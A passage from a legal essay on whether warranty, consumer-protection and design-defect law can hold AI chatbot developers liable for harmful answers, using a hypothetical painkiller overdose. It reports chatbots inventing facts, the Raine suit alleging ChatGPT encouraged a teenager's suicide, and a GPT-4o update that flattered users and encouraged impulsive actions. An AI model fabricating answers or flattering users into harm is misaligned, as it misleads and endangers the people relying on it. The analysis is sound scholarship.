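Wilken could identify an iPhone's core function because people buy it as a phone. A chatbot also has many uses, but none is central in the way that calling is to a phone. A developer might say that a chatbot's core function is to write fluent responses to requests. By that definition, the painkiller answer was a success, and hardly any chatbot could be unfit.

The Code points toward a broader definition. It refers to ordinary "purposes", in the plural, and to how people use such goods, so the developer's idea of its product does not alone determine what those purposes are. If millions of people regularly ask a chatbot about their health, answering health questions is one of its ordinary purposes, just as city driving was an ordinary purpose of the Bronco II. The best evidence of how people use the chatbot would be the developer's usage records.

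This would only partly help the woman. Her letter, her tax question and her question about painkillers could all count as ordinary uses, but she would still have to show that the chatbot lacked even basic fitness for one of them. *Minkler* and *In re iPhone 4S* suggest that one terrible answer is not a breach if the chatbot answers most questions about medicines correctly. Merchantability is therefore badly suited to rare, dangerous failures, which matter most for safety.

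*Birdsong* would be less of an obstacle. The iPod played music as Apple had designed it to, and the danger came from the volume a listener chose. In this case, the woman asked an ordinary question, and the chatbot itself supplied the dangerous number. Her father was also actually hurt.

She might do better to complain about a fault that affects everything the chatbot does. A poor map app is one weak function among many, but a tendency to confidently state made-up facts can spoil a letter, a tax return or a medical answer, much as a bad motherboard spoils every program on a computer. She would then need to prove that the chatbot invents facts often enough to be unfit, but not which use is the core. *Kent* shows how much frequency matters.

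### How many wrong answers does the trade accept?

Imagine two popular chatbots. When Chatbot A can't answer a question correctly, it makes up an answer 60% of the time and otherwise says it doesn't know. Chatbot B makes up an answer in only 5% of such cases.

These guessing rates apply only to the questions a chatbot can't answer correctly, so its overall error rate also depends on how many it can. Suppose that A and B each answer 500 out of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the other 500, A gets 300 wrong, or 60%, while B gets 25 wrong and declines to answer 475. If A instead answered 700 questions correctly, at the same guessing rate it would get 180 wrong. To get only 25 wrong, it would have to answer almost 96% of the questions correctly.

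A gap this wide between popular products would be a problem for a legal standard based on the trade. The official comment to section 2-314 requires quality "comparable to that generally acceptable in that line of trade". For bulk goods such as grain, it describes "fair average" as the middle belt of quality, which excludes a delivery made up entirely of the worst. An average works for grain because most sellers deliver roughly the same thing, but there might be no product halfway between 5% and 60%.

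A buyer could argue that B has changed what the trade should accept, since its developer has shown that a chatbot can admit ignorance most of the time. A's developer would reply that its chatbot passes without objection because customers keep buying it. It could add that B, which guesses less, left 475 questions unanswered while A left only 200, and that someone brainstorming names for a café might prefer a system that always gives an answer.

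A's developer has the better argument on the text of the Code, because the comment refers to what is generally acceptable, not the best available. If popular products differ this much, trade practice can exclude a chatbot that is far worse than all of them, but it gives courts little basis for judging the ones in between. The legal minimum would rise if buyers began to reject systems that often guess, or if the industry agreed on a standard.

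A higher price could also raise the standard of fitness. The comment calls the price "an excellent index" of what the seller owes when the intended quality is in doubt, so a customer on an expensive professional plan can expect more than one on the cheapest. Under the comment, evidence that a seller took care in making or selecting the goods is also relevant to whether it broke the warranty, so a developer could point to its testing. This is in tension with Titone's view in *Denny* that a warranty claim does not depend on how reasonably the manufacturer behaved.

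### When marketing supplies the purpose

A developer can make this much easier for a buyer by giving its product a purpose. Suppose the company takes the woman's chatbot, changes its instructions and sells it as a "health edition" for families who manage several medicines. Even if the model is identical, the new name and description can create an express warranty under section 2-313. They also define the "contract description" under section 2-314, so a court would compare the product with other health tools rather than with chatbots in general. The error rates that buyers will tolerate probably vary less among health tools than among chatbots.

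The new name also helps identify the product's core function. Apple could argue that an iPhone with poor maps was still a good phone, but the seller of a health edition couldn't plausibly defend its bad health advice by saying that it writes excellent poems. In *Denny*, Ford's own marketing manual showed that it had sold the Bronco II for commuting and city driving. An advertisement in which a daughter checks her father's tablets would similarly show that a chatbot had been sold for questions about medication. The seller of a legal edition that invents court decisions would be just as exposed to liability.

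Like any specialized product, the health edition would still only have to meet a minimum level of quality unless the company promised more. One overdose might not prove that it was unfit, but frequent mistakes of that kind would be strong evidence. The company could no longer dismiss medicines as one use among thousands.

Most marketing is vaguer than this, and much of it is sales talk that lawyers call puffery. "The world's most helpful assistant" is praise that nobody can test, whereas "checks every dose against a licensed drug database" is a factual claim that an expert can confirm or disprove. Many claims about AI fall between the two. "Safe and reliable" sounds like praise, but it is closer to a description when the product is sold to give medical information. "Answers medical questions" is a factual claim, but it is true even if the chatbot answers them badly. A company that advertises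 a high score on a medical exam makes a factual claim about the exam, but has not clearly promised the same accuracy to someone asking about a relative's medication.

A buyer who relies on a specific advertising claim can still lose in court if she is vague about where she saw it. The iPhone 4S buyers said that Apple had warranted Siri to perform as advertised. Wilken dismissed their express warranty claim because they had not given the warranty's exact terms, and told them to identify the particular commercials and web pages each had relied on. In *Minkler*, the plaintiff pointed to two statements that, on their face, promised very little. Apple had described its new software as a "major initiative", and its chief executive had said that Maps would get better the more people used it. Davila held that neither statement had created a warranty, because the license provided Maps "as is".

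An advertisement for a general-purpose system typically shows a few impressive tasks and leaves viewers to imagine the rest. The law gives buyers a remedy at most for what the company showed or stated. A developer that wants to avoid express warranties therefore has a reason to describe its product as broadly as possible, and a broad description also makes it harder to identify the product's ordinary purposes.

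### Suing over the price instead

In 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a lawsuit about Siri without anyone having to show that an iPhone was unfit. In June 2024 the company announced a more capable, AI-based Siri and began advertising it for that fall's phones. The phones arrived without those features, and in 2025 Apple postponed the features to 2026 (The Daily Record, *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M*, 2026). Peter Landsheft filed the first proposed class action in March 2025 (Law360, *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*), and seven related cases followed.

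The buyers argued that Apple's advertising had led them to pay more for their phones than they otherwise would have. The Next Web reports that they relied on California's laws against false advertising and unfair competition. Clarkson Law Firm's *Second Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) also cites the National Advertising Division, an industry body that reviews advertisements, which found Apple's AI claims misleading.

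This theory avoids the rule that defeated the earlier Siri buyers, because a phone can make calls and still be worth less than its owner paid if an advertised feature is missing. The facts in 2024 were also simpler, since the advertised features were not on the phones at all. In 2011 Siri worked some of the time, so the parties could argue about how good it had to be.

Consumer protection law is not always easier for buyers. Wilken also dismissed the earlier buyers' consumer protection claims because they had not identified the advertisements that misled them. We can infer little from Apple's settlement about how a court would have ruled, since it includes no admission of wrongdoing (Quartz, 2026). 9to5Mac reports that a judge gave the settlement preliminary approval after a hearing on July 8, 2026, rejecting an objection that it grouped together buyers whose claims had very different values.

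The settlement comes to less than $7 per phone, based on the estimate of roughly 37 million phones in JBizNews' *Apple Pays $250 Million to Settle Lawsuit Over Siri AI Features* (2026). It offers between $25 and $95 per device, but even at $25 the fund would run out after 10 million phones, before legal fees, so it can pay these amounts only if most owners don't file claims. They have until December 21, 2026 to file, according to AppleInsider's *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features* (2026).

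A chatbot subscriber could use the same theory if a company charged extra for a medical feature that did not exist or did not work as advertised. State attorneys general can also enforce consumer protection statutes, so a developer that claims its chatbot is safe and reliable may face an enforcement action even if no subscriber can prove a warranty. But damages based on a price premium cover only what buyers overpaid, which for the woman might be a few dollars a month, and not the cost of her father's hospital stay.

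### Europe's rules for digital content

European consumer law gives the woman a better starting position. The EU's Digital Content Directive, Directive (EU) 2019/770, covers digital content and digital services, so she would not need to argue that her subscription was a sale of goods. Consumers who provide personal data instead of paying have much the same rights as paying customers if the company uses that data for more than supplying the service or complying with the law. A free chatbot that uses people's conversations for other purposes could therefore fall under the directive.

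The company has to meet two sets of requirements. The directive calls those that come from the contract "subjective". They include the agreed description, quality and functions, and fitness for any particular purpose that the consumer made known before the contract and the company accepted. Requiring acceptance is stricter on consumers than section 2-315, under which an American seller only needs reason to know the purpose. A subscriber who clicks through a sign-up page has no chance to get the company's acceptance.

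The "objective" requirements apply whether or not the contract mentions them. The service must be fit for the purposes for which people normally use services of the same type, and have the qualities and performance that consumers can reasonably expect. Courts judge those expectations partly by the company's public statements, including its advertising. The iPhone 4S buyers had to show that particular commercials amounted to an exact warranty. Under the directive, by contrast, an advertisement can raise the general standard of quality, although the company can avoid this by showing, for example, that the statement could not have influenced the purchase.

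The directive does not say how reliable a chatbot must be, and if popular chatbots differed as much as A and B, reasonable expectations would be as hard to establish in the EU as in the United States. But a doubtful case is more likely to favor the consumer in the EU, because if a problem appears during the contract, a company that supplies a service continuously generally has to prove that the service met the requirements, whereas an American buyer has to prove the breach.

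Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content must be of satisfactory quality, judged by what a reasonable person would expect given its description, price and other circumstances. In appropriate cases, quality includes fitness for "all the purposes for which digital content of that kind is usually supplied". Davila's point that an iPhone has a multitude of uses would carry much less weight under this wording. If companies usually supply chatbots for both letters and health questions, being good at letters does not make up for being bad at health questions. The Act also lists safety and freedom from minor defects as aspects of quality, so its standard is well above the basic fitness that California's courts have required.

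Two limits in the UK Act could keep its quality rules from protecting chatbot users. The rules apply only if the consumer pays for the content or gets it free with something else she paid for, so handing over data is not enough. The Act also treats digital content, which it defines as data produced and supplied in digital form, differently from services. The text of an answer fits that definition, but a company could argue that it is selling access to a service. It would then mainly have to use reasonable care and skill, and the woman would again have to prove something close to negligence.

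In both the EU and the UK, the main remedies are for the company to fix the problem or reduce the price, and EU consumers can also end the contract if that fails. Compensation for further losses, such as the tax penalty, depends on national law in the EU and on ordinary contract damages rules in the UK.

European law also covers changes to a chatbot during a subscription. The directive requires the company to supply the updates needed to keep the service up to standard throughout the subscription. The company may make other changes only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason. If a change makes the service more than slightly worse, the consumer can usually leave without charge. In the UK, updated content must still meet the original standards of quality, fitness and description. Sony's warning that updates might remove some functions helped it defeat the warranty claims in California.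 A chatbot company in Europe could not rely on such a warning alone if an update made its product noticeably worse at answering questions about medicines.

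## Can developers disclaim these promises?

In the United States, chatbot companies usually avoid arguments about fitness by having customers agree at sign-up that there is no warranty. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the woman with the painkiller question would accept ChatGPT "as is", that is, with whatever faults it has. OpenAI disclaims merchantability and fitness for a particular purpose by name, and does not warrant that the service will be accurate. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and Google's American terms (2026) contain similar disclaimers.

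### What customers agree to

The companies also make users responsible for catching mistakes. OpenAI's users agree not to rely on answers "as a sole source of truth or factual information", and Anthropic's agree that they should not rely on them "without independently confirming their accuracy". Google tells users "don't rely on the services for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice", unless the terms for a particular service allow it. OpenAI also forbids using an answer about a person to make medical or other important decisions about them. Under a literal reading of this rule, the woman would have broken it by giving her father the dose.

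All three companies exclude consequential damages, which are further losses caused by a failure, such as her tax penalty. They also cap their liability for any other losses. If she had paid $20 a month for a year, the cap would be $240 at OpenAI or Google, which count twelve months of fees, and $120 at Anthropic, which counts six. Anthropic's American consumers also agree to cover its losses from claims related to their use of the service. Under that term, the daughter might have to reimburse Anthropic if her father sued it, though a court might well refuse to enforce the term. OpenAI and Google require such an indemnity only from businesses.

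Business customers get slightly more. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also provide the service "as is", cap liability at twelve months' fees, and require customers to warn their own users to check factual claims. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement has a similar cap but adds a promise that the service will materially match its documentation. That promise could help a business if a documented function is missing, but it is much less useful when an answer is wrong, because the same agreement does not guarantee accuracy.

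### What American sales law allows

The Uniform Commercial Code permits most such disclaimers. Under section 2-316, a written disclaimer of merchantability must mention merchantability and be conspicuous, meaning a reasonable person ought to notice it. A disclaimer of fitness for a particular purpose must be written and conspicuous. A seller can also usually exclude both warranties with a commonly understood phrase like "as is". AI companies put their disclaimers in capital letters to make them conspicuous. Anthropic explains in its terms that it does so "to make sure that you see it".

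Express warranties are harder to disclaim. If a seller makes a specific promise and also disclaims it, courts try to read the two consistently, and the promise prevails if they can't. A developer that promises to check every dose against a drug database cannot cancel that promise with the words "as is". But the buyer may have trouble getting the promise into evidence, because a final written contract can exclude earlier statements. OpenAI's terms include a clause making them the entire agreement.

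Product names can conflict with disclaimers too. OpenAI sells a version of its chatbot called ChatGPT for Healthcare, but its *Service terms* (2026) describe its services as "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". A hospital could argue that the name defines what it bought. OpenAI could reply that health care also involves paperwork, and that its terms require users of this version to verify the information and exercise their own judgment.

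Under Section 2-719, a seller may limit the buyer's remedy to a repair or refund, but if that remedy "fails of its essential purpose", the buyer regains the Code's ordinary remedies. In *Fiorito Bros., Inc. v. Fruehauf Corporation* (1984), the Ninth Circuit upheld a finding that a promise to repair or replace had failed in this way. A cap based on fees is harder to attack on this ground, because the company can always pay it.

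The seller may also exclude consequential damages unless doing so is unconscionable (grossly unfair). The Code presumes that an exclusion is unconscionable when it covers personal injury from consumer goods, but not when the loss is commercial. If a chatbot counts as goods, its developer would therefore have more trouble limiting damages for an overdose than for a business's lost profits.

Section 2-302 lets a judge refuse to enforce any term that was unconscionable when the parties made the contract. Courts usually look for both an unfair bargaining process and an excessively one-sided result. California applies a similar rule to all contracts, so a subscriber there can use it even if the chatbot counts as a service rather than a good. An unfair process is easier to prove, since consumers can't negotiate the terms. Birhane (2026) analyzed the terms of six generative AI services and cites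 earlier research showing that people do not understand such agreements well. A one-sided result is harder to prove, because a company can argue that $20 a month does not pay for insuring every customer's tax return. OpenAI's users agree to individual arbitration unless they opt out within 30 days, so few of these disputes may produce a public ruling.

### A $1.95 million mistake

Washington's highest court enforced a software company's cap on damages even though the company had known about the bug. In 1993 M.A. Mortenson, a construction contractor, used Timberline's software to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital. According to ENR's *Liability Disclaimers Lead Way As Digital Age Issues Weigh In*, the bid was for $70 million. The program crashed five to seven times that day, but the staff continued because their data looked correct each time they reopened it. The bid came out about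 $1.95 million too low.

In *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000), Mortenson sued Timberline over a bug in its software. During the lawsuit, Mortenson discovered that an internal memo had alerted Timberline's developers to the bug in May 1993, before Mortenson ordered the software. But the license that came with the disks limited Timberline's liability to the license fee. A majority of the Washington Supreme Court held that the license was part of the contract and that the limit was not unconscionable.

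The dissent in *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corp* would have treated the license as a proposed change to a contract the parties had already made, which would bind Mortenson only if it had agreed. This argument would be less helpful to a chatbot subscriber, because she normally accepts the terms when she opens her account.

*Mortenson* concerned a commercial loss, and judges may be more protective of consumers. In *Tadych v. Noble Ridge Construction, Inc.*, the Washington Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down a clause in a building contract that gave two homeowners only one year to sue over defects. According to *Worried about new court decision's impact on liability limits* (2023), an alert from the builders' association BIAW, the majority thought that such limits "shock the conscience" because state law allows six years. A chatbot subscriber has about as little bargaining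 power as those homeowners, but her contract limits how much she can recover, as Mortenson's did, rather than how long she has to sue.

### Consumer statutes and injured bystanders

Two well-known consumer statutes probably do not cover a hosted chatbot. The federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975 prevents a company that gives a written warranty on a consumer product from disclaiming the implied warranties, though the company may limit how long they last. But the Act covers only tangible products, and it does not require a company to give a written warranty. A company that sells a talking toy with a one-year written warranty therefore could not disclaim merchantability, but one that sells only a subscription to the chatbot inside the toy probably could.

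California's Song-Beverly Consumer Warranty Act is stricter, because it adds an implied warranty to retail sales of consumer goods even if the manufacturer gives no written one. To sell goods "as is", a seller must attach a conspicuous notice explaining in simple language that the buyer bears the risk of poor quality and the cost of repairs. The Act fits a hosted service badly, because a subscriber receives nothing to which a company could attach the notice. Massachusetts goes further and makes disclaimers of implied warranties unenforceable against consumers, but a subscriber there would first have to show that an implied warranty applied to her chatbot.

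The father has a much better answer to the disclaimers because he never agreed to them. Even if he had, the Third Restatement does not let sellers of new products use disclaimers to defeat defect claims for personal injury. This rule has roots in *Henningsen*. Chrysler's contract limited the buyer to replacement of defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles, and the other major American carmakers used the same form. Justice Francis refused to enforce it, partly because buyers could not get better terms from a competitor. AI companies' consumer terms are similarly uniform, but Francis was also concerned about dangerous cars on public roads, so his reasoning does not apply as strongly to a clumsy letter.

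### Rights that a contract cannot remove

Consumers in the UK and the EU keep their statutory rights to digital content of adequate quality whatever the contract says. Anthropic still offers its service "as is" in the UK edition of its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), but acknowledges that it cannot exclude paying subscribers' rights to a service that is of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described. It also accepts unlimited liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

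Under the EU's Digital Content Directive, a company can supply something below the normal standard only if it tells the consumer which specific characteristic falls short and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this when making the contract. A general statement in the terms of use that answers "may not always be accurate" would probably fail both requirements. A box stating that the chatbot gets one medication question in fifty wrong would have a better chance, and would give the consumer useful information. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive bans waivers of liability for defective products.

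Businesses have less protection, but UK courts can still reject a supplier's standard terms. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, the supplier generally has to prove that an exclusion or cap is reasonable. In *St Albans v. ICL*, a council used ICL's software to count its residents for a local tax. The software overstated the population by almost 3,000, so the council set the tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. ICL's contract capped its liability at £100,000, although the company had £50 million of insurance. The trial judge found the cap unreasonable, and in 1996 the Court of Appeal reduced the damages but left that finding in place.

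In *Kingsway Hall v. Red Sky* (2010), a hotel had bought a booking system that never worked properly. Red Sky's standard terms excluded promises of fitness on the assumption that customers had studied its product documents before buying, but it had given the hotel none. The judge held that the exclusion did not apply, and that it would have been unreasonable even if it had. An AI developer that publishes test results and offers a free trial could more easily defend its terms.

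*Mortenson* might therefore have ended differently in England, because Timberline would have had to justify its cap. But a British company that buys from Anthropic on its standard terms may not benefit from this test, because Irish law governs those terms and disputes go to an arbitrator in Dublin.

### A warranty against known defects

In 2010 the American Law Institute proposed a software warranty that sellers could not exclude. Under its *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts*, a company that is paid for software promises that the software has no material hidden defects the company knew about at the time of supply. The principles also cover paid access to software, so they would avoid the dispute over whether a chatbot is goods. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation jointly opposed the draft. The principles are recommendations, and no state has enacted them.

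Mortenson would have had a strong claim under this rule. The bug was serious, Timberline's developers knew about it before the sale, and a contractor could hardly have found it with ordinary testing.

An AI model is a harder case if its developer has published its error rates. Suppose a company releases a system card, a report on a model's tests, which states that the model gets 4% of medication questions wrong. This weakness is no longer hidden from a hospital whose buyers read the card, but it is less clear that the company has disclosed it to the woman. The Institute's commentary treats a defect as disclosed if a reasonable buyer would understand that it exists and what it is, and most subscribers have probably never opened a system card.

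The average could also hide a worse problem. Suppose the company's own tests show that the model is wrong 30% of the time when a patient also takes a blood thinner, but it publishes only the 4% average. The warranty should then apply, because the company knew about a specific and serious failure that its customers were unlikely to discover. But if the company had never tested questions about blood thinners, it would not have known about the failure, and the warranty would not have applied. The rule rewards developers for disclosing the failures they find, but it gives them no reason to look for more and might even discourage them from looking.

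### Promises that businesses can get

Large customers can often negotiate a service-level agreement, which typically covers how often the system is available and sometimes how quickly it responds. If the developer misses the target, the usual remedy is a credit against future bills. A promise of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A chatbot could meet that target while giving wrong drug doses all month. A hospital with enough bargaining power could also ask for an accuracy target, but it and the developer would have to agree on the test questions and who marks the answers.

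Indemnities for copyright claims are more common. If a publisher sues a business for using an AI system's output, the developer agrees to defend the business and pay any damages. Google Cloud covers claims about its training data and the output. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reports that most major providers had introduced some protection by the end of 2023, but generally not for users of free versions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's liability caps do not apply to these indemnities, so the protection can be worth far more than a year's fees.

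The exceptions are broad, though. OpenAI does not pay if the customer ignored its safety or citation features, or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. It also excludes output that the customer modified or combined with another company's products, as many deployers do when they build a model into their own software. Google has excluded products that are not yet generally available, according to contract terms quoted in Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*.

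None of these indemnities would cover the overdose. OpenAI's business agreement requires customers to indemnify OpenAI against claims related to the applications they build. If a pharmacy built its assistant on OpenAI's model and a patient sued OpenAI over a wrong dose, OpenAI could ask the pharmacy to pay.

Insurers back something closer to a promise of fitness. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has backed performance guarantees for AI since 2018. The seller promises its customer that the system will reach an agreed level of performance, and the insurer covers the seller's payments if the system falls short. Suppose a hospital and a developer agree that at least 98% of 10,000 sampled answers about medicines must be correct. The hospital gets paid if 300 answers are wrong (97% correct) but not if 150 are wrong (98.5% correct), even if one of those 150 seriously injured a patient.

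Such a guarantee compensates the business for poor performance, but an injured patient still has to bring a separate claim. It also requires the parties to choose a task and a way to measure success, and a subscriber who types any request she likes into a text box has done neither.

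## When is the design of a general-purpose model defective?

If a court accepts that the chatbot is a product, the father who took too much painkiller can recover damages by proving that its design was defective. He does not need to show that anyone made him a promise, and no one has to decide what the chatbot is for. American courts use two main tests for defective design, and California's highest court decided leading cases on both.

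### A loader, a Camaro and two tests

In 1970 Ray Barker, a substitute operator with little training, was using a high-lift loader to raise lumber on sloping ground at a building site. The loader began to tip, he jumped off, and falling lumber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had outriggers (side supports that keep a machine from tipping), a roll bar and seat belts. The trial judge told the jurors to consider whether the loader was unreasonably dangerous for its "intended use", and they sided with the manufacturer.

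In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), the California Supreme Court reversed the lower court's judgment, partly because manufacturers must also design for uses they did not intend but could reasonably foresee. This rule avoids much of the difficulty that general-purpose products create in warranty law. A developer can easily foresee that people will ask its chatbot about painkillers, even if it did not build the chatbot for that purpose.

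The court gave claimants two ways to prove a defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in an intended or foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant first shows that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. Jurors can consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much it would have cost, and its disadvantages for users.

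*Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994) limited the consumer expectations test. Another car hit Terri Soule's Camaro, and a front wheel broke loose and crushed the floor into her feet, fracturing both ankles. The court held that jurors should not use the test to judge such a design, because ordinary drivers do not know how a wheel assembly should behave in a particular collision. It reserved the test for cases where everyday experience is enough to show that a product was not even minimally safe, such as a car that explodes at a stoplight.

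Section 2(b) of the Third Restatement drops consumer expectations as a separate test. The claimant must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. He does not have to build a prototype, but will usually need an expert. Some states follow this rule, but others, including California, do not require an alternative design. The father would therefore have an easier case in California, where the developer would have to justify its own design.

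Matthew and Maria Raine rely partly on consumer expectations in their suit against OpenAI. Their son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, at 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Jurors who believe that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to end his life would need little, if any, technical testimony to conclude that something was wrong with it.

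The painkiller answer is harder to judge by what ordinary users expect. Most people know that chatbots make mistakes, so a developer can argue that an ordinary user expects an occasional wrong dose. People also can't tell from everyday experience how many harmless medical questions a chatbot should refuse to avoid one dangerous answer. That design problem is closer to the one with the wheel assembly in Soule, so the father would probably have to use the risk-utility test.

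### Which choices count as design?

An expert can point to the place on a loader's drawings where the outriggers should be. Nothing comparable shows where a model's output will include advice to take an overdose, but the developer makes many choices that affect how likely this is.

Lawyers blame five features of ChatGPT in their petition to have the California cases handled together, which accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026): a memory that stored intimate details about users, humanlike mannerisms, a heightened tendency to flatter and agree, a habit of prolonging conversations, and round-the-clock availability. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* cautions that such a motion is a partisan document. Round-the-clock availability is also a weak example, since almost every online service offers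 it and few people would think closing one at night made it safer, but OpenAI controls all five features.

Some of these choices are much easier to challenge than others. Age checks, memory and filters are separate components that a developer can add or remove without retraining the model. *Garcia*, the Character.AI case, relied heavily on such components. System instructions, which a developer or deployer gives the model before a conversation starts, are almost as easy to change. An expert could add an instruction to check every dose, then ask the model about the father's painkillers again.

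The behavior that a developer rewards in training is harder to isolate. If the developer rewards answers that users like, the model may learn to agree with people who are wrong. A different reward might make the model more likely to contradict a delusional user, but would also change how it edits letters and explains tax rules. Training data presents the same problem on a larger scale. Removing unreliable medical websites might prevent some wrong doses, or it might make the model less accurate about rare drugs. The surest way to find out is to train a second model, which few injured people could afford.

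A claimant who challenges a model's training will depend heavily on experiments that the developer has already run and must hand over in the lawsuit. A claim about a missing filter is cheaper to bring. This puts more legal pressure on the parts around the model than on its training, where developers do much of their alignment work.

### A safeguard that passes at 1% and fails at 4%

Suppose a chatbot has ten million users who each have 500 conversations a year, for a total of five billion. Each year, its answers seriously harm 2 users per million, or 20 people. A safeguard would halve that rate, preventing 10 injuries a year. If we value each injury at $10 million, the safeguard would avoid $100 million of harm a year.

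The safeguard costs $20 million a year to run. It also blocks some harmless requests, such as a nurse's routine question about a dose, and each wrongly blocked request costs the user about 50 cents in lost time and usefulness. Whether the safeguard is worthwhile depends on how often it blocks harmless requests.

| Conversations wrongly refused | Number a year | Cost of refusals | Total cost of safeguard | Harm avoided |
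|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 million | $25 million | $45 million | $100 million |
| 4% | 200 million | $100 million | $120 million | $100 million |

At 1%, the safeguard costs less than half of what it saves, so leaving it out looks like a defect. Costs and savings are equal at 3.2%, and by 4% the safeguard costs more than it saves, so the developer was right to leave it out. Jurors do not normally fill in a table like this, but they have to make the same comparison somehow, and a change in this percentage, which users never see, can reverse their verdict.

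If the evidence shows only that the rate is somewhere between 1% and 4%, the burden of proof may decide the case. Under *Barker*, the developer has to show that its design was justified, so it loses if the jury cannot tell whether it was. Under section 2(b), the father loses in that situation because the burden is on him.

He could also propose a narrower safeguard. Suppose that 2% of conversations are about medicines, and that a filter checks only those. If it wrongly refuses 4% of them, the 4 million refusals cost $2 million, which brings the total to $22 million with the same $20 million in running costs. The filter would be worth having if it prevented just three injuries a year. A developer that proves a broad safeguard was not worth having has therefore not shown that its design was acceptable, because a narrower safeguard might have been.

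The 50-cent figure is the easiest to dispute. A refusal may harm someone who needs to know whether two drugs are dangerous together, while someone who wants a poem can try again later. If wrong refusals at the 1% rate caused three serious injuries a year, the safeguard's benefit would fall from $100 million to $70 million. It would still be worth its $45 million cost, but by a much smaller margin.

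### The whole model or one missing safeguard?

That calculation compares the same chatbot with and without the safeguard. A developer would prefer the jury to weigh everything the chatbot does. If each of the five billion conversations is worth 50 cents, the chatbot provides $2.5 billion of benefits a year and causes $200 million of harm. It would pass this test even if it injured ten times as many people. The safeguard would not affect the verdict at either rate of refusal.

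The case law leaves some room for this approach. *Barker* refers to the benefits of "the challenged design", which could mean the whole loader or only its lack of outriggers. In *Denny*, Ford defended the Bronco II's rollover-prone design by pointing to its off-road advantages. Under the Restatement's commentary, courts should also consider the product's overall safety. An alternative design is not good enough if it would have prevented the claimant's injury but introduced equal or greater dangers elsewhere.

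Developers can also argue, on practical grounds, that no individual jury would see the combined cost of the safeguards claimants propose. After an injury, it is easy to think of the one safeguard that would have prevented it, and each such safeguard looks cheap on its own. Suppose a hundred claimants each propose a filter that wrongly refuses only 0.1% of conversations, costing users $2.5 million a year. If the filters block different conversations, together they wrongly refuse 10% of all conversations, at a cost of $250 million a year.

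The case for judging the safeguard alone starts with what claimants want. The father is asking why this chatbot had no dose check, not asking the court to take chatbots off the market. The chatbot's skill at writing poems is irrelevant to that question unless a dose check would make the poems worse. Similarly, a car's overall usefulness would not excuse leaving out a $50 seat belt. Weighing the whole product would protect the most useful systems most, giving their developers the least reason to fix a fault even when the fix is inexpensive. David Owen, a torts scholar, calls the narrower comparison "micro-balancing" and argues that courts generally use it in practice.

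The narrower comparison is better, provided that the jury counts the safeguard's effects on every user. The jury should compare two complete versions of the chatbot that differ only in the safeguard. The developer can then show that a filter makes the model worse at answering nurses' questions or overlaps with other filters, but it gets no credit for benefits that both versions share. This comparison fits Section 2(b) well, because that section focuses on what an alternative design would have changed. The hundred filters remain a problem, since each jury sees only one of them. However, a developer could offer evidence about the safeguards it already has and how often they block people by mistake.

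Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that general common-law rules, which judges develop case by case, can govern new technologies without special statutes. The risk-utility test supports his view because courts can apply it to a chatbot without changing it. But until appeals courts say which comparison is correct for a general-purpose system, two juries could apply the same test to the same evidence and reach opposite verdicts.

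### Proving that a safer design was possible

An earlier version of the same model is useful evidence, because the developer cannot claim that a design it once sold is impossible. But the earlier version may have been worse in other ways. If it gave fewer wrong doses only because it refused most medical questions, the jury has to weigh the loss of useful answers against the better safety record.

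A rival's product shows that a safer system is possible, but the comparison is fair only if the two products are otherwise similar. If the rival's model guesses less often, for instance, the claimant's expert would have to show that less guessing, rather than some other difference between the models, would have prevented the injury.

The Raines point to an alternative design already in OpenAI's own product. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Their *First Amended Complaint* also alleges that OpenAI's systems tracked Adam's decline but never stopped it. If both allegations are true, OpenAI could detect the danger and already had a way to act on it.

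That would be strong evidence of feasibility, but it would not prove that blocking was the better design. A user loses very little when ChatGPT refuses to reproduce a song, but ending a conversation with a suicidal person could leave him alone at the worst moment. The Raines would do better to compare ChatGPT with a version that stops discussing methods and puts the user in touch with a person.

A later fix can also show that a safer design was feasible, but courts are wary of this evidence because companies might avoid making improvements that could be used against them. Federal courts do not allow it as proof of a defect, though a claimant can use it to show feasibility if the company disputes that. California restricts it in negligence claims but not in strict liability claims. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a strict liability case, the state's Supreme Court allowed evidence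 that a vehicle maker had later switched to a stronger metal for a gearbox. If the Raines offered as evidence the safeguards that OpenAI announced on the day they sued, it could therefore matter whether they did so under strict liability or negligence.

The best-known example of a reversed design choice is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI released the update on April 25 and found that it had made the model much too eager to please. The company wrote that, besides flattering people, the update validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On April 28 it began restoring an earlier version.

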